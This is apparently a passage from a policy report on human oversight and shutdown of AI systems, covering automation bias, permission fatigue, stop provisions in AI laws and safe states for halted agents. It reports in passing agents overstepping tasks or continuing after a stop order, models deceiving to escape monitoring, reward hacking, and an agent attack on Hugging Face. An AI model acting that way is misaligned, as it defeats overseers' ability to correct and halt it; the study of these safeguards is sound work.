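The database can't show why people leave an available stop unused. Perez describes a February 2026 accident at a Massachusetts station in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and the steps caught his shirt. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. Anyone could have seen the danger, and nobody needed permission to press the button, whereas people supervising an AI system often can't tell that anything is wrong.

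They also tend to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. With each image they saw a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

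| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The suggestions were simulated, so the results may not apply to the tools hospitals use.

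An AI system can improve decisions on average even if its overseers are bad at catching its mistakes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without help. *BiasLab* (2026) similarly reports that people given hiring recommendations by a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, though without AI they chose from the different groups at equal rates.

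Overriding an algorithm's advice more often does not necessarily lead to better decisions. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who appeared to make more exceptions to a job test's recommendations hired worse workers on average. Green (2021) recounts in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that judges in American courts have often overridden a risk algorithm's advice to release defendants, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

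Green surveyed 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, a rule an agency can satisfy by having an official rubber-stamp the result. Others leave the final decision to a person. The strictest demand "meaningful" oversight, in which the official can overrule the algorithm, understands it and does not rely on it too much. Green found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies expect. Explanations sometimes make people trust wrong advice more, and automation bias persists after training. Green concluded that the policies give false reassurance and help agencies adopt algorithms they should have fixed or rejected.

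This is strong evidence against relying on an official to catch each bad decision. It applies less directly to stopping a system, because evidence of a fault can build up over many decisions. Suppose a clerk at the furniture wholesaler notices only one wrong delivery date in five, about as poor a record as the inexperienced radiologists'. If noticing one error doesn't affect the chance of noticing another, the clerk has an 89% chance of noticing at least one of the first ten. The chance would be lower if the clerk had stopped looking, and noticing one error helps only if the clerk then checks the other dates.

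### Time to take over

Even a person who knows something is wrong needs time to act. The best measurements come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, then ask the driver to take over. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on these handovers. They cite an earlier analysis in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to start steering or braking deliberately, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

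Researchers have commonly given distracted drivers seven seconds to take back control of the car, which some studies found too short for drivers to understand the situation. A few drivers take much longer than average, so a limit based on the average puts them at risk. But drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues suggest predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended time limits left an average of six seconds after the driver first responded.

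Many of these studies used simulators, but Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads for *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. The drivers had to supervise their cars throughout. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver-assistance system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the two vehicles came closer to a collision in the next five seconds than in the previous five. The danger therefore often kept growing after the driver had control, though this doesn't show that drivers made things worse, since a gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect.

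Someone taking over from a software agent may need minutes to understand what it has done. Unlike a car on a motorway, an agent that makes bookings can usually pause before the handover, so the clerk taking over has as long as necessary, except to deal with payments already in progress.

### Approving too many requests

Many agents ask permission before they act, so the user can stop each action, but users quickly tire of these requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read them carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the request showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request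 to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports a 2026 experiment that included seven agent actions that went beyond the user's task, such as adding $12 of travel insurance. When the agent asked participants about every action, they approved 40% of the overreaching ones. Participants who had first written rules about when the agent should ask approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, which excludes those their rules had already blocked. Counting the blocked actions, the agent still carried out 60% of the overreaching actions in this second group. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 it carried out.

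Repeated approval is weak evidence that users trust a tool. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that it may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A tool that learned from past approvals could ask for approval less often because its user had stopped reading the requests.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with time, because people who hand work to an agent lose practice in the skills they need to supervise it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this effect in industrial automation in 1983. The evidence for AI agents is newer and includes many self-reports from users, so nobody yet knows how quickly these skills fade.

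### Blame without control

An overseer who can't prevent a failure may still take the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, but the person protects the technology and the company behind it rather than the driver.

Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had wrongly inferred it from the level in another tank. Managers had also kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

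In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that people who passively monitor a mostly reliable system predictably lose attention. Htin recounts the 2018 Uber crash, in which the car's software failed to classify a pedestrian correctly while the safety driver was streaming a television programme. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin argues that the driver became a "liability sponge" for faults in the design. Social workers who use predictive algorithms also risk blame, either for ignoring a score if a child is hurt or for following it if it proves biased.

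The driver was still responsible for watching the road, and the argument doesn't excuse every inattentive operator. It is more persuasive when applied to Uber, which chose to rely on hours of passive attention. Buytaert's rule that responsibility follows control would hold the driver responsible for having watched television and Uber responsible for how it designed the job. If the law instead lets a company meet its duty by naming an overseer, the company has little reason to check whether that person could intervene in time.

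### Where people have intervened well

Oversight seems to work better when the person has information the machine lacks. Green notes one encouraging case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, reports that some judges outperform algorithmic recommendations. Additional information helped researchers predict those judges' decisions, which suggests the judges were using relevant facts the algorithm had missed.

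People also intervene on their own initiative when they are paying attention. In the takeovers by braking or steering that Wang and Zhou analysed, drivers began to act before the system switched off 65.6% of the time. Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupt it more often than new users do when something looks wrong, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. But they also let it run without approving individual steps more often than new users, who do so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users may be replacing routine approval with closer attention to unusual events, though the figures don't measure how many mistakes they miss.

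Better-designed requests could save users' attention for the cases that need it. The system tested in *Options, Not Clicks* let users approve a limited range of actions once, then automatically allowed the 41.9% of the agent's tool calls that fell within that range. Users chose a limited permission 46.3% of the time, compared with 13.3% under the ordinary design. The study was small, and asking less often doesn't by itself make people better at spotting a harmful request.

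How the overseer's job is set up matters as much as how the screen is designed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers know they may override the system, train on cases where it is wrong, and face no career penalty for slowing the work down. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating shifts and regular practice of the underlying skills. Htin suggests requiring judges to write down their reasoning before they see a risk score, so that the score can't shape their first impression.

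Most of these are proposals, and an organisation should test them before relying on them. Green would require government agencies to publish evidence that a proposed form of oversight works, and to win public approval, before they use an algorithm. The wholesaler could get such evidence from its rehearsal with deliberate errors. If its clerks miss too many, it should have ordinary software reject any booking outside the week the customer asked for.

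## What the laws require

Few AI laws require anyone to be able to stop a system, or to stop one when something goes wrong. Perez surveyed forty laws, treaties, standards and company frameworks that govern AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. The survey excludes older laws that now happen to cover AI, such as vehicle codes, and does not count measures that cut off a single user while the service continues for everyone else. As of July 2026, the United Kingdom, Canada, India and Australia, among others, had no binding AI statute.

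The seven laws contain three kinds of rule. Some require the provider to build in a way to halt the system, some require a company to suspend it, and others give a public authority the power to stop it. An effective shutdown needs both a working way to halt the system and someone who is required to use it.

| Law | Capacity built in | Company's duty to stop | Authority's power to order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
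| EU AI Act (2024) | Stop procedure for high-risk systems | Deployers suspend high-risk systems; providers correct, disable, withdraw or recall them | National authorities, over systems on the market; the European Commission, over general-purpose models |
| Vietnam, Law on AI (2025) | None | Developers and providers fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident | State agencies can require suspension or recall |
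| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (2020) | Recommended only | Companies activate an emergency shutdown on request | The head of any central agency, to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI (2026) | Implied at most | Implied at most | A minister can order a company to end a breach of its safety duties |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | None | Providers stop generating and transmitting illegal content | Regulators can suspend the service |
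| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | None | Providers limit or stop the service on finding a major security threat | Regulators can suspend or stop the service |
| California, AI Transparency Act (2024) | None | Providers revoke the licence of a customer who disables the labelling of AI content; the customer stops using the system | None, though public lawyers can sue a customer who carries on |

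Perez counts only the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law and Korea's 2020 Act as affecting a system in operation. The others affect a service or one customer's right to use a system. Several of the remaining 33 documents mention stopping but don't require anyone to do it. For example, the US standards institute NIST recommends mechanisms to deactivate a system that departs from its intended use.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

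The AI Act's most detailed rules for stopping AI systems cover high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. If an employer buys a screening tool and finds that it rejects almost everybody over fifty, six provisions could apply.

| Article | Who acts | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | The provider builds the means; the employer's overseer uses it | The overseer's judgement | Halt the system in a safe state |
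| 26(5) | Employer | Reason to think that using the tool as instructed may present a risk | Suspend use; inform the provider or distributor and the authority |
| 20(1) | Provider | Reason to think the tool breaches the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it |
| 79 | National market surveillance authority | A finding that the tool presents a risk and breaches the Act | Order correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days at most; step in if the company fails to act |
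| 82 | The same authority | A finding that the tool presents a risk although it complies | Require the company to remove the risk |
| 83 | The same authority | Persistent formal faults, such as a missing CE marking | Restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall it |

The Act does not define a safe state. For the screening tool, it would presumably mean that waiting applications go to a person instead of expiring. No public authority can press the stop button or order anyone to press it. The authorities' powers concern products on the market, and extend to a tool already in use only because the Act defines recall to include taking a system out of service or disabling it.

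The employer's duty arises when using the tool according to the provider's instructions may create a risk. Perez objects that the Act gives the employer no independent means of finding such a risk. An employer that keeps statistics on its rejections would notice this fault but might miss a subtler one. Even after the employer suspends the tool, the provider's other customers can keep using it until the provider or an authority acts.

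Providers must report a serious incident to the authority within 15 days, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for certain incidents such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Perez points out that the Act sets the order in which the parties inform one another but not the order in which they act, and that it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

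The duty to act can also pass to a company that is less able to carry it out. If a reseller puts its own name on another firm's high-risk system or substantially modifies it, the reseller becomes the provider. The original firm may still run the underlying model on its servers, but it owes the reseller only cooperation, information and reasonable technical access. The Act requires this help mainly so that the reseller can prove the system complies, and it does not mention help with stopping the system.

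Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) of the Act cover logging. A high-risk system must automatically record events that help people recognise risks and monitor the system in use. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Hosts may delete their own logs much sooner, so a company that builds a high-risk system on a hosted model should not rely on the host's records. The Act specifies what the log must contain only for certain biometric systems, so the employer's log might show that the tool ran on a given day but not why it rejected a particular applicant.

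Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The postponement includes the stop procedure, the suspension duty, the provider's duty to correct or recall, and the logging rules. The authorities' powers in Articles 79 to 83 have applied since 2 August 2026, but few of the Act's requirements apply to a hiring tool until the postponed duties begin. An employer that discovered an unfair tool today would have to rely mainly on discrimination and data-protection law.

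### General-purpose models and published weights

Article 93(1)(c) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can underlie many different products, to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power since August 2026.

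Companies can sign the Commission's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Code adds a commitment to act without being told to. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory that itself finds the systemic risks of its model unacceptable will hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary.

Any of these steps is simple for a hosted model, but for published weights, withdrawal and recall have to be considered separately. Withdrawal means preventing further supply, which requires the cooperation of hubs such as Hugging Face as well as the developer. Perez found no rule addressed to such hubs in the forty documents.

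The Act defines recall as a measure *aiming* to get a system back from its users or to disable it. A developer cannot do either to copies that other people hold. Because the definition requires only that aim, a developer might satisfy the Commission by publishing a warning and asking people to delete their files, though no court has yet ruled on this. Such a recall would mostly reach companies that want to obey the law. It would have had little effect on WizardLM-2, which spread after Microsoft took down its own copy.

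The Act also partly exempts open-source AI. It does not apply to AI systems released under a free and open-source licence unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's prohibitions, or are subject to its transparency rules, such as those on deepfakes. The developer of an open general-purpose model need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

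These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of the most capable open models must therefore assess and reduce the risks of those models, as developers of closed ones do.

A company that uses open weights for a high-risk purpose gets no exemption either. The lender in the earlier example, which retrains an open model on old loan files and lets it reject applicants, would be both the provider and the deployer of the credit system, because it built the system and uses it under its own name. From December 2027 it would have to build the stop procedure, keep the logs and suspend the system if a risk appeared, even if the model's original developer could do nothing. The authorities can therefore use the Act to stop the use of open models one organisation at a time, if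 they can find the organisation.

### Vietnam, Korea and China

Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, the most complete national law in assigning responsibility for stopping an AI system. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it and help with the repair. State agencies can require a suspension "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail in its duties.

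Under Vietnam's law, systems already running when it took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time the authority can have a system suspended if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm. No incident has to occur first, so for now the authority can act earlier against these systems than against new ones.

Korea's 2020 Act lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, regardless of the company's opinion of its own product. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies install a shutdown function, so a company that never installed one could argue that it has good cause not to comply. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across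 the central government with no dedicated institution behind it.

The newer Korean Act, in force since January 2026, does not fix this. A minister can order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. The Act mentions emergency shutdown once, in a clause that funds research on how to implement it.

China's rules mainly control information. Under the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, and correct the fault, for example by retraining the model. Regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious.

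The 2026 measures on human-like services such as companion chatbots are broader, because a provider must also act on a major security threat. Regulators can suspend new registrations and, if the provider refuses to correct the problem, order it to stop the service. Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if people's lives or health have been harmed. These fines are small for a large company, so an order to stop the service is the more serious penalty.

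The halting provisions that Perez reproduces from the final 2026 text do not require a person to take over a conversation. The provider can comply by switching off a function or the whole service. Perez's extracts cover only halting, so other parts of the measures could still contain a takeover duty. The May 2026 guidelines call for people to keep control, but they are not binding.

### American states: reports, and one licence rule

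American law focuses on reporting incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require a report to an office in the state's financial regulator within 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours.

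Both laws define these incidents carefully, and include cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. But Perez notes that neither law authorizes anyone to interrupt the model or specifies what the office receiving the report should do with it. Reports may still lead developers to stop running a model, because a developer that has described a dangerous failure to the state in writing would struggle to explain later why it kept the model running.

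Twelve states have also passed laws on companion chatbots. Operators must disclose that the user is talking to a machine and refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but none of the laws requires an operator to end a conversation.

California's AI Transparency Act comes closest to requiring a shutdown, though for a much narrower reason. Providers must make their systems able to mark AI-generated content with information about its origin. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. When the model runs on the licensee's own machines, the provider has no technical means of enforcing this. Other licensees can keep using the same model.

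California nearly adopted a general shutdown rule in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill, SB 1047, that September. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to promptly enact a "full shutdown" of training, the model and every derivative, but only where the developer controlled them. A developer could therefore publish its weights and still comply, because the duty would not cover copies on other people's machines. This limit kept the bill from requiring the impossible, but it also made the duty easier to meet for developers who published their models.

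SB 1047 would also have required developers to state in advance when they would shut a model down, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. In some circumstances, it would have extended the shutdown requirement to operators of computing clusters.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

No U.S. federal law provides for stopping a running AI system. The government's June 2026 order to Anthropic was an export-control measure. The following month, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would add a section to the Homeland Security Act creating a dedicated power to stop AI systems.

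| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI systems developed with computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices |
| Companies covered | Those that operate such a system, offer it to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| Capabilities required | Stop inference; end users' access; suspend a risky account, user or pattern of use; shut the system down |
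| Covered incidents | Interference with a lawful shutdown instruction; unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage; a system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism; loss of control |
| Reporting | Within 15 days of learning of an incident |
| Emergency order | Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an incident has occurred, action proportionate to it |
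| Duties under an order | Preserve the weights and telemetry (records of the system's operation); notify operators and users; confirm compliance, which the department then checks |
| Appeal | A petition to the Secretary within 48 hours, which does not suspend the order; silence for five days counts as refusal; review by a federal appeals court on a petition filed within 60 days |
| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions |

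Perez found the duty to preserve weights and telemetry in no other American proposal. Preserving them keeps the order reversible and gives investigators something to examine. The department would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as graduated measures such as slowing the system or moving users to an earlier version.

The bill mainly covers hosted models. A developer that only publishes weights offers no hosted service, though a lawyer could argue that "other similar mechanism" covers publishing weights. A hosting company that earned enough from an open model would be covered. The department must revise the definitions every year and consider how companies make their weights available, so it could later try to cover open developers. It would then face a problem that SB 1047 avoided, because the new bill requires a company to be able to "shut down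 such technology" without limiting this to copies the company controls. A developer that both hosts and publishes a model can't shut down copies that others have downloaded.

The revenue test also leaves a gap if each model counts as a separate system, because a new model has no revenue from the previous year and so falls outside the law until at least the following January. Companies now replace their best models every few months, so the law might seldom cover the newest and least understood ones. The department could close this gap by treating a developer's successive models as one technology.

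Three of the four kinds of incident require no actual harm, which allows action before a disaster. Loss of control includes any case where a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could include a coding agent that finishes a fix after its user tells it to stop. A company with millions of users might then have to report such incidents constantly, unless the department narrowed the definition.

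In the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors cite two recent events as problems the bill addresses: the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the government's use of export law against Anthropic's models. The bill probably covers neither. Its definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. But the test arguably stopped being structured when the agents reached the open internet, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment.

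In Anthropic's case, somebody had shown a way around the models' safeguards. The emergency power would not have applied, because this is not one of the four kinds of incident it covers.

The penalties would burden smaller companies more than larger ones. A company just above the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, which is less than even the ordinary maximum penalty. A company that earns $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day and could pay the $20 million maximum out of that. The department could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which might matter more to the largest companies.

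The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it.

A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including incident reporting, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. In November one of its sponsors proposed keeping state laws that protect people better than the federal rules.

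### A British power over data centres

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP in the British Parliament, proposed a clause in the government's cyber security bill that would create a last-resort power over data centres that run AI. Members of several parties supported it. UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) records that the House of Commons had not considered the clause as of 3 June. Lord Clement-Jones then tabled a revised version in the House of Lords. It appears in the August list of amendments to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

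Under the Lords version, regulations could let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or a widely used AI system in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

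The clause goes into more practical detail than most laws in force. Data centres and AI providers would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, maintain a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order. Companies could go to the High Court, which could cancel requirements or award compensation.

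A data-centre order could also stop open-weight models running in the building, regardless of who had published or modified them, but it might stop everything else there too. Perez found that no law in force covers the servers or their power supply.

The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September 2026. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*. The government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people could still get it or build it elsewhere, according to a BBC report summarised in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

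That is a good objection to using the power against a model that attackers run abroad, but it is weaker when the system doing the damage runs in a British data centre, because turning it off would at least interrupt the attack. In October the government proposed its own amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it is meant to help understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The amendment would not replace the proposed power to end an emergency.

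### What developers promise

Developers' own frameworks mostly concern whether to build or release a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes three situations that depend on competitors' actions, and in two of them the company commits to delay development and deployment as needed. Google DeepMind's framework requires the company to withhold a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. Under its framework, OpenAI promises to halt further development of a model that reaches Critical, the highest danger level, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Perez found that none of the three frameworks contains a procedure for stopping a model that customers are already using.

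Even a promise to halt development may mean less than it appears to. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that it had rolled back part of a model's training in February, after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how it earned rewards, and had frozen some training environments in April. Neither step was public when it happened, so outsiders could not have known that the company had intervened in training.

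Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard, which calls for rollback plans, focuses more on running systems. Microsoft's developers must make sure that overseers can understand when and how to interrupt a system, and must describe how to turn features off. But the standard assumes that a means of interruption exists and does not require anyone to build one. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, recommends internal controls and outside audits but does not mention how to halt a system.

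Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the EU's Code of Practice, and Measure 4.2 of the Code covers withdrawing a model after release. This commitment on models already in use is clearer than any in the companies' own frameworks, though each company still decides for itself when the risk has become unacceptable.

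## What stopping costs and how a service restarts

Most of these laws require a stop without specifying how to carry it out. That hardly matters for an escalator, which anyone can stop by pressing a button, but shutting down a chemical plant in the wrong order can cause the accident that the operators wanted to prevent.

### Stops that cause accidents

A refinery or reactor holds material that is hot, under pressure or partway through a reaction. If operators cut the power or close a valve without regard to what is inside, the reaction may run out of control or the plant may release toxic gas. Engineers therefore plan the order of the shutdown in advance and build several layers of protection. In the layers Perez describes, an operator first responds to an alarm. If that fails, sensors trigger valves that bring the plant to a defined safe state, with relief valves and physical containment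 as further backups. In a common design, a loss of power also moves the plant towards the safe state.

In the United States, a court that halts work at a dangerous site must let the people needed for an orderly shutdown stay, and only qualified operators may carry out an emergency shutdown. After a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit order one.

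A system can also reach an apparently safe state and then leave it. On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 72 tank cars of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*, the engineer applied seven hand brakes. The railway's rules required at least nine, and holding the train by hand brakes alone would have taken 17 to 26. The engineer tested the hand brakes with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the test gave a false result.

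The air brakes needed a running engine to maintain their pressure. That night the only running engine caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed. The air leaked out too slowly to trigger the automatic brakes, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the town and exploded, killing 47 people. The investigators identified 18 causes and contributing factors, but the immediate problem was that shutting down the engine gradually released the air brakes holding the parked train.

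### Safe states for agents

The EU's AI Act does not define "safe state". Based on the train example, one possible test is whether a halted system and whatever depends on it would stay harmless overnight, even if someone who knew nothing about the system switched off something else nearby.

If an agent is halted while paying a deposit, the payment should either not have left the account or appear in a record the agent reads before acting again. The agent may pay again if the bank has taken the money and staff restart it from a copy of its state saved before the payment. In *ACRFence* (2026), the transaction was duplicated in all 10 trials that restored an agent from such a copy and in none of the 10 trials without a restore.

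Ordinary payment software avoids duplicates by attaching a key to each request and ignoring a second request with the same key. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that an agent's model writes the request from scratch each time, so the key may not match. The furniture wholesaler could avoid this by having ordinary software make the key from the order number.

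An agent halted during a software update might leave 17 of 40 servers on a new version that can't read the other servers' data. A safer method is to install the new version alongside the old one everywhere and switch over only when every copy is ready. A halt before the switch leaves a working system. *Cordon* (2026) does something similar for agents' actions in general, by holding changes back so it can discard them if the task is aborted. In its tests on fixed sequences of actions, the rollback itself took only 2.9% of the measured time. Running the failed step and checking that the task could resume took most of the rest.

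An email can't be held back if the customer needs to read it now. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs actions and offsets completed ones with further actions, starting with those that depend on others. The wholesaler would first withdraw the delivery date it had emailed to the customer, then cancel the haulier's slot. If the haulier refused, a person would have to take over. Perez also proposes that the law delay the final effect of some actions, for example by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable, but only where the possible harm justifies the wait. Few designs offer even basic reversal. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it coded.

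Hospital tasks are harder because doing nothing can hurt the patient. If a hospital halts an agent that reads blood results and tells a nurse when to adjust a drip, the drip continues at the last rate, which may be wrong within the hour. In the safe state, a named clinician has the list of open tasks and knows when each is due. The hospital should therefore complete this handover before halting the agent, unless the agent is actively doing harm.

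### Depending on one provider

A handover to people works only if they can still do the job. In a survey published in April 2026, Zapier, which sells software for connecting different providers' AI, asked 542 executives at large US companies what would happen if their main AI vendor's services ended the next day. Only 6% said they could stop without interruption, while 20% said they would lose efficiency but keep their core functions. 47% said they would lose at least one key function, and 27% said they relied on their vendors for most or all of their operations. These figures are a rough guide, because the executives were predicting the effects of an interruption and Zapier profits from worries about dependence on one vendor.

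Many companies already pay more than one provider. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, based on a survey of 100 large companies, reports that OpenAI receives about 56% of their spending and that 44% of the companies use Anthropic's models in production. It also cites a separate panel of about 1,000 companies, of which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% must have used both. A second contract is only a partial fallback, though, because a company may have written its instructions, tests and connections to other software for one model.

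In Zapier's survey, 89% of executives believed they could change vendors within a month. Among those who had tried, 58% said the move had failed or taken far more effort than expected. Even a month would often be too slow. The June 2026 order left users without Fable 5 for 18 days, so a company that needed a month to switch would have had no replacement throughout.

Manual procedures are the other fallback, and there is little evidence on how well they work. American hospitals, banks and electricity companies must plan for emergencies, but Perez found no rule requiring them to be able to provide their services without AI. Staff lose practice while an agent does their work, so a manual fallback probably gets weaker the longer the agent performs well. Perez proposes a duty to maintain a defined minimum of service, such as enough to triage patients or authorise payments. A regulator would need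 a similar plan so that it could act without the systems it might order stopped.

The costs of a stop can also outlast it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. Perez cites a study reporting that deepwater permits fell by about 71% and the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs. Rigs moved abroad, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. The spill itself may account for some of this, but rigs that have moved abroad do not automatically return when a halt ends.

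### When a possible stop becomes too expensive

In the earlier example with invented numbers, stopping a harmful model prevented 900 of a possible 1,000 in losses. A host that only suspects harm should stop the model if the probability of harm multiplied by 900 is greater than the loss that stopping would cause. That loss grows as customers come to depend on the model.

| Cost of stopping | Probability of harm above which a stop is worthwhile |
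|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 200 | 22% |
| 400 | 44% |
| 900 | Never worthwhile, even if harm is certain |

Every row assumes an equally dangerous model and an equally effective off-switch. But with a stopping cost of 400, the host needs much stronger evidence before it stops than it does at 50, and the harm continues while it gathers that evidence. A fallback that cut the cost from 400 to 100 would lower the threshold from 44% to 11%, so spending on fallbacks also helps the host stop early.

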